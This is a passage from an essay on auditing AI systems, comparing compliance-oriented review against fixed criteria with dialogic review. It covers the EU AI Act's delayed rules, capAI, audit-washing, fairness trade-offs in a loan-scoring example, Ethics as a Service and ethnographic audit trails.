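These rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The main reason for the delay is a shortage of criteria. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations are supposed to turn them into technical standards. A system built to those standards is then presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023,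 and the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. It attributes a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the rules to start only after it had confirmed that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates prevent slow standard-setting from delaying the law indefinitely, but companies may have to comply before they know the detailed criteria.

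Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Whether or not the requirements are excessive, the delay shows a drawback of fixed criteria that their supporters tend to overlook. Fixed criteria can be applied quickly, but they take a long time to write, and AI has changed a great deal since May 2023.

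### capAI: an ethics-based audit for the AI Act

In *capAI*, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) turned ethics-based auditing into a procedure for this self-assessment. They worked from the 2021 draft of the Act, so their account of its fines and risk categories is out of date. But the procedure still shows how a company could get from a principle such as fairness to something a reviewer can check.

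The review covers five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For CV-sorting software, the company would state the software's purpose, the values it has committed to and its performance targets before writing any code. It would then record who was responsible for each step and how it dealt with failures. The procedure produces three documents.

| Document | What it contains | Who can read it |
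|---|---|---|
| Internal review protocol | The checks at all five stages | The company, and others if a contract or court case requires it |
| Summary datasheet | The system's purpose, functions and performance | The public, through an EU database |
| External scorecard | A summary of purpose, values, data and governance | Customers and others, if the company publishes it |

Floridi and colleagues treat legal compliance as the foundation, add technical robustness, and put ethics on top. They consider the ethical layer the hardest to assess because it requires a judgement about trade-offs. capAI therefore requires the company to state where it chose between competing aims. It also adopts the seven criteria for a good audit, including collaboration between auditor and auditee, so it builds some dialogue into a compliance procedure.

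A reviewer using capAI can confirm that the company recorded a trade-off, but the trade-off may still be a bad one. Suppose the company writes that it accepted a lower pass rate for older applicants in return for more accurate rankings. The record is complete, but an older applicant might still consider the decision indefensible. That applicant would probably never read the record, because the detailed protocol is confidential. Floridi and colleagues describe the assessment as "independent", but the procedure is mainly for companies that assess themselves.

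### Box-ticking and audit-washing

The usual objection to compliance-oriented review is that it becomes a box-ticking exercise. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, warn that developers often treat an ethics tool as a one-off test, pass it and forget about it, which can leave them with a false sense of security. They recommend that developers review a system at three points, asking first whether it is the right system to build, then whether they are building it in the right way, and after release whether it still works as it should. Repeated reviews help, but each one can still become a box-ticking exercise. At AstraZeneca, some employees worried that colleagues were preparing for the audit rather than improving how they governed AI.

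Another danger is that companies treat a minimum standard as a maximum. As the German Marshall Fund paper points out, they may aim for whatever the auditor measures and go no further. A company with an impact ratio of 0.81 has little reason to spend money on reaching 0.95. Companies may also avoid learning things that could count against them.

Goodman and Trehu use "audit-washing" for a weak or unclear audit that lets a company claim credit without doing the work. Their example is the privacy assessments that American companies had to obtain after settling cases with the Federal Trade Commission. The assessors judged each company against goals the company had set for itself. One of Google's assessments suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period.

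Another of their examples is the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. In their 89-page final report in July 2020, the auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and criticised its decisions on posts by President Trump. But they had no agreed standard to apply, and nobody could make Facebook act. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, though not all.

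These examples suggest that audit-washing is a better argument for fixed criteria than against them, as long as the auditee doesn't write the criteria. Facebook's auditors made open-ended judgements, and HireVue's audit, which relied largely on conversations, also ended in a dispute over how the company described it. A company can advertise a thoughtful discussion as easily as a certificate, and the discussion is harder for outsiders to check. Goodman and Trehu themselves recommend stating clearly who audits what, why and by which standard.

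### Questions that criteria cannot settle

The case for dialogic review starts from conflicts between good principles. Suppose a bank uses software to reject loan applicants who are likely to default, and two groups of applicants have different default rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters rejected | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers rejected | 100 | 40 |
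| Share of defaulters rejected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable borrowers rejected | 20% | 5% |

The software seems fair in two ways. It catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and a rejection is equally likely to be correct. Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be rejected as one in group B. This follows from arithmetic. If *d* is the share of applicants who would default, *s* the share of defaulters rejected and *c* the share of rejections that are correct, then the share of reliable borrowers rejected is

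*d* / (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*) / *c* × *s*.

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. When *d* differs between the groups, the bank cannot equalise all three measures unless every rejection is correct or it catches no defaulters. An auditor can check any of the three, but measuring them does not show which one the bank ought to equalise.

In a 2021 article on when auditors should intervene, Mökander and Axente note that such tensions have no fixed solutions. They conclude that one of an auditor's main jobs is to prompt ethical deliberation at important points in development.

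A supporter of fixed criteria can reply that a legislature can settle a conflict once for everyone. capAI mentions car insurance, where women tend to be safer drivers but insurers are not allowed to use gender to set the price. Insurers don't have to debate this with each customer. The reply is persuasive where a law exists and fits the case, but someone had to reason about the conflict before the law existed.

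Morley and colleagues go further and reject verdicts of "fair" and "unfair". They compare fairness to speed: one car can be faster than another, but calling a car fast in absolute terms makes no sense. But the comparison still allows a pass mark. Governments set speed limits so that drivers and police know when to act, without deciding what "fast" means in the abstract.

### What open questions uncover

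People can also game a fixed measure or improve only what it covers, as Microsoft and Amazon seem to have done after Gender Shades. An open discussion is harder to prepare for because nobody knows the follow-up questions in advance, but a fluent speaker may talk the group out of a valid concern. Better testing also reduces gaming. NIST, for example, uses photos that developers have never seen.

The best argument for open questions is that they reveal problems nobody had listed in advance. HireVue's audit, for example, found the problem with minority applicants' short answers. In Copenhagen, the experts asked why correct alerts had not helped dispatchers, a question that would not have come up in a test of the software's accuracy.

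In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Wu (2024) describes observing a non-profit organisation between October and December 2023 as it built software to report on international conferences. Its chatbot answered questions by finding relevant passages in transcripts. The manager worried that it would quote a politician without recognising whether they were in office at the time, and so present a private opinion as a government's position. The team treated this as a performance problem, but it was also an ethical one, since diplomats might rely on the answer, and a standard fairness test would not have covered it. One safeguard was a button that showed users the passages behind each answer.

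Discussion can identify a problem without showing how large it is. HireVue's auditors learned about the short answers from a comparison of ethnic groups, and the Dutch bank's employees could not tell from their conversation how often the bank wrongly suspected customers. A dialogic review cannot answer this sort of question unless it leads to measurement.

### Whether outsiders weaken responsibility

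Morley and colleagues mention another drawback of outside review. If outsiders make the ethical decisions, employees may become less sensitive to ethical problems, lose the skill of dealing with them and stop feeling responsible. A developer who knows that an auditor will judge the training data may ask only what the auditor will accept. On this view, internal review forces a company to make its own choices and answer for them.

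This is plausible, but Morley and colleagues support it with a philosophical paper by Floridi, not a study of employees. The evidence from the cases is mixed. In the start-up that prepared for the AI Act, developers dismissed several requirements as paperwork for auditors. At AstraZeneca, however, the prospect of outside auditors led managers to discuss the company's principles with their teams, and some New York employers began to document their systems.

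Many ethics workers at technology companies felt responsible but could not stop a product launch, so their sense of responsibility did little to help users. The argument is therefore a weak reason to keep outsiders away, and a better reason to make employees explain their decisions to those outsiders instead of waiting for a verdict.

### Power, friendliness and cost

People who reason together are rarely equals. In the laboratory that Wu studied, the director set the software's overall goals and design, while others could only suggest details. In the study of the card game, employees kept quiet to avoid seeming too negative. A discussion in such a workplace may end in agreement because junior staff have given up arguing.

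With fixed criteria, a junior analyst can point to a missed threshold, which a director will find harder to explain away. But power still affects which criteria are chosen, as the reported lobbying over the scope of New York's law suggests.

Collaboration can also make auditors friendly towards the company. capAI's remedy is the 2021 proposal to withdraw licences when a system fails. Auditors who check fixed criteria face the same temptation when the auditee pays them, as in New York, but someone else can repeat their calculation. It is much harder to prove that an auditor failed to ask a difficult question.

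Neither style clearly requires fewer resources. The session at the Dutch bank took about 17.5 hours of staff time, plus preparation and a facilitator, while AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours. But a bank with 100 systems would need 1,750 hours to hold one such session on each, and would have to start again whenever the systems changed, whereas software can repeat a statistical test with little extra work. The German Marshall Fund paper warns that audits can divert scarce resources from innovation, especially at small and new companies. The Digital Omnibus eases the burden on small companies by letting them meet parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way.

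The most serious weakness of dialogic review is that nobody has to act on it. That was true of the review in Copenhagen and of Facebook's far more prominent audit. It would help to require the system's owner to answer each recommendation in writing by a set date and give reasons for rejecting any. An inspector could check compliance with this rule without making ethical judgements.

### A record of decisions as developers make them

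Wu's proposal is meant to give reviewers better evidence about how developers reached their decisions. Wu criticises current audits for starting from a fixed set of principles and for examining a system only after developers have built it. AstraZeneca's auditors, for example, began with the company's five principles, so they might have missed a problem that fitted none of them. By the time the auditors arrived, interviewees might also have forgotten or tidied up their reasons for a choice.

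Programmers already keep audit trails, which log each change to a system. An "ethnographic audit trail" would also record how people made the important decisions. A social scientist or ethicist would work inside the laboratory, attend its meetings and write down the date of each decision, the alternatives, who took part and why they chose as they did. In the bank's case, a later auditor could find out whether the developers had discussed the reliable borrowers in group A, and who decided that a 20% rejection rate was acceptable.

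The criticism of existing audits is somewhat overstated. Google's framework follows a product during development, and capAI starts at the design stage. But both rely largely on documents and interviews from people with an interest in how the record looks, so an observer would still add useful information.

Wu acknowledges that nobody has tested the method as an audit. It would be expensive and hard to repeat across many systems, so it makes most sense in high-stakes fields such as health. An observer also can't record everything and needs enough technical knowledge to notice which changes matter. Companies may refuse to admit outsiders. Wu got access partly by being able to code and help with the work, and found that people with more programming skill received more trust. An observer who becomes a useful colleague may judge the team too leniently, which is also a risk with friendly auditors.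 Developers might also hold their frankest conversations when the observer is away.

### Ethics as a Service

Morley and colleagues propose dividing the work between outsiders and employees. They argue that a company has too much freedom if it writes its own principles, picks its own tools and audits itself, but that rules dictated entirely by an outside body cannot adapt to circumstances and leave employees nothing to decide. Their name for the proposal, "Ethics as a Service", comes from cloud computing, where a provider can supply the basic infrastructure and let customers build their own applications on it.

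| Task | Independent ethics board | Company employees |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Develops a code with the people it affects, and reviews it regularly | Define what each principle means for a particular system |
| Tools | Evaluates tools and approves a list | Choose from the list and use the tools |
| Review during development | Sets the process | Carry out the review at three stages |
| Audit | Audits the company's conduct, its process and the system's effects | Publish how they followed the process, and who decided what and why |

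For the loan software, the board might write that the bank must not treat groups unfairly. The employees would decide whether this means equal error rates for reliable borrowers, choose a test from the approved list, and publish their reasons. The board would then audit the result.

This arrangement answers several objections because employees keep responsibility for their choices, outsiders do the auditing, and the public can read the reasons. However, the employees define what the principle means, so they could pick a definition that their software already satisfies. Morley and colleagues warn about this manipulation when they criticise existing tools. Publication makes it easier to notice, but the board would need the power to reject the definition to prevent it.

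The board's independence is also limited. In a related framework, Morley and colleagues count board members as independent if the company does not employ them, even if they are closely involved with it and sign nondisclosure agreements. A nondisclosure agreement could prevent a member who disagreed with the company's public account from saying so.

Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with AI start-ups, was trying out part of the idea in 2021. Three of the six authors worked there at the time, and a fourth, Floridi, chaired its ethics board. The authors admitted that they did not yet know whether the approach would work in practice.

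### Designs that combine the two

The Dutch audit of nine algorithms shows that the two approaches can be combined. Besides checking the fixed criteria, the auditors asked how officials used each algorithm's output and what this meant for citizens. They could report where an algorithm failed the criteria and also describe problems that the criteria did not anticipate. The Impact-AI method also combines the two approaches by turning open interviews into ratings.

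The bank could sensibly reason first and measure afterwards. Bank staff, independent experts and people the bank had refused loans could discuss which errors matter most. Someone with the authority would then set a measure, a limit and the rules for choosing data, and publish the reasons. Auditors who had taken no part in the discussion would test the software. If they found a harm that the measure did not cover, the discussion would reopen, and the bank would have to reply by a fixed deadline.

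Reasoning with developers and checking their compliance are better done by different people. An auditor who does both, as in the 2021 scheme for ethics-based auditing, would find it awkward to report later that the agreed measure was a poor one. If the jobs are separate, one group can work closely with developers while the group that checks compliance keeps its distance. This costs more, so a company could reserve the full procedure for systems that affect people's jobs, money, health or freedom.

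### Who may decide what the criteria mean

Even in a combined design, someone must decide what "fair" means for the loan software, and the proposals differ on who that is. The 2021 definition of ethics-based auditing leaves the choice to the organisation. Ethics as a Service leaves it to employees, within a code that an outside board develops with the people affected. The AI Act sets general requirements and leaves much of their technical meaning to standards organisations. Mökander and Axente want policymakers to give guidance on resolving such conflicts.

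Someone who favours compliance-oriented review will want a public authority to choose the measure before the audit starts, so that the bank cannot pick one its software passes. A supporter of dialogic review will answer that a distant authority may choose badly for a particular group of borrowers, who should have a say. Both could accept the same test results, including the 20% and the 5%, and still disagree about who has the right to decide whether they are acceptable.
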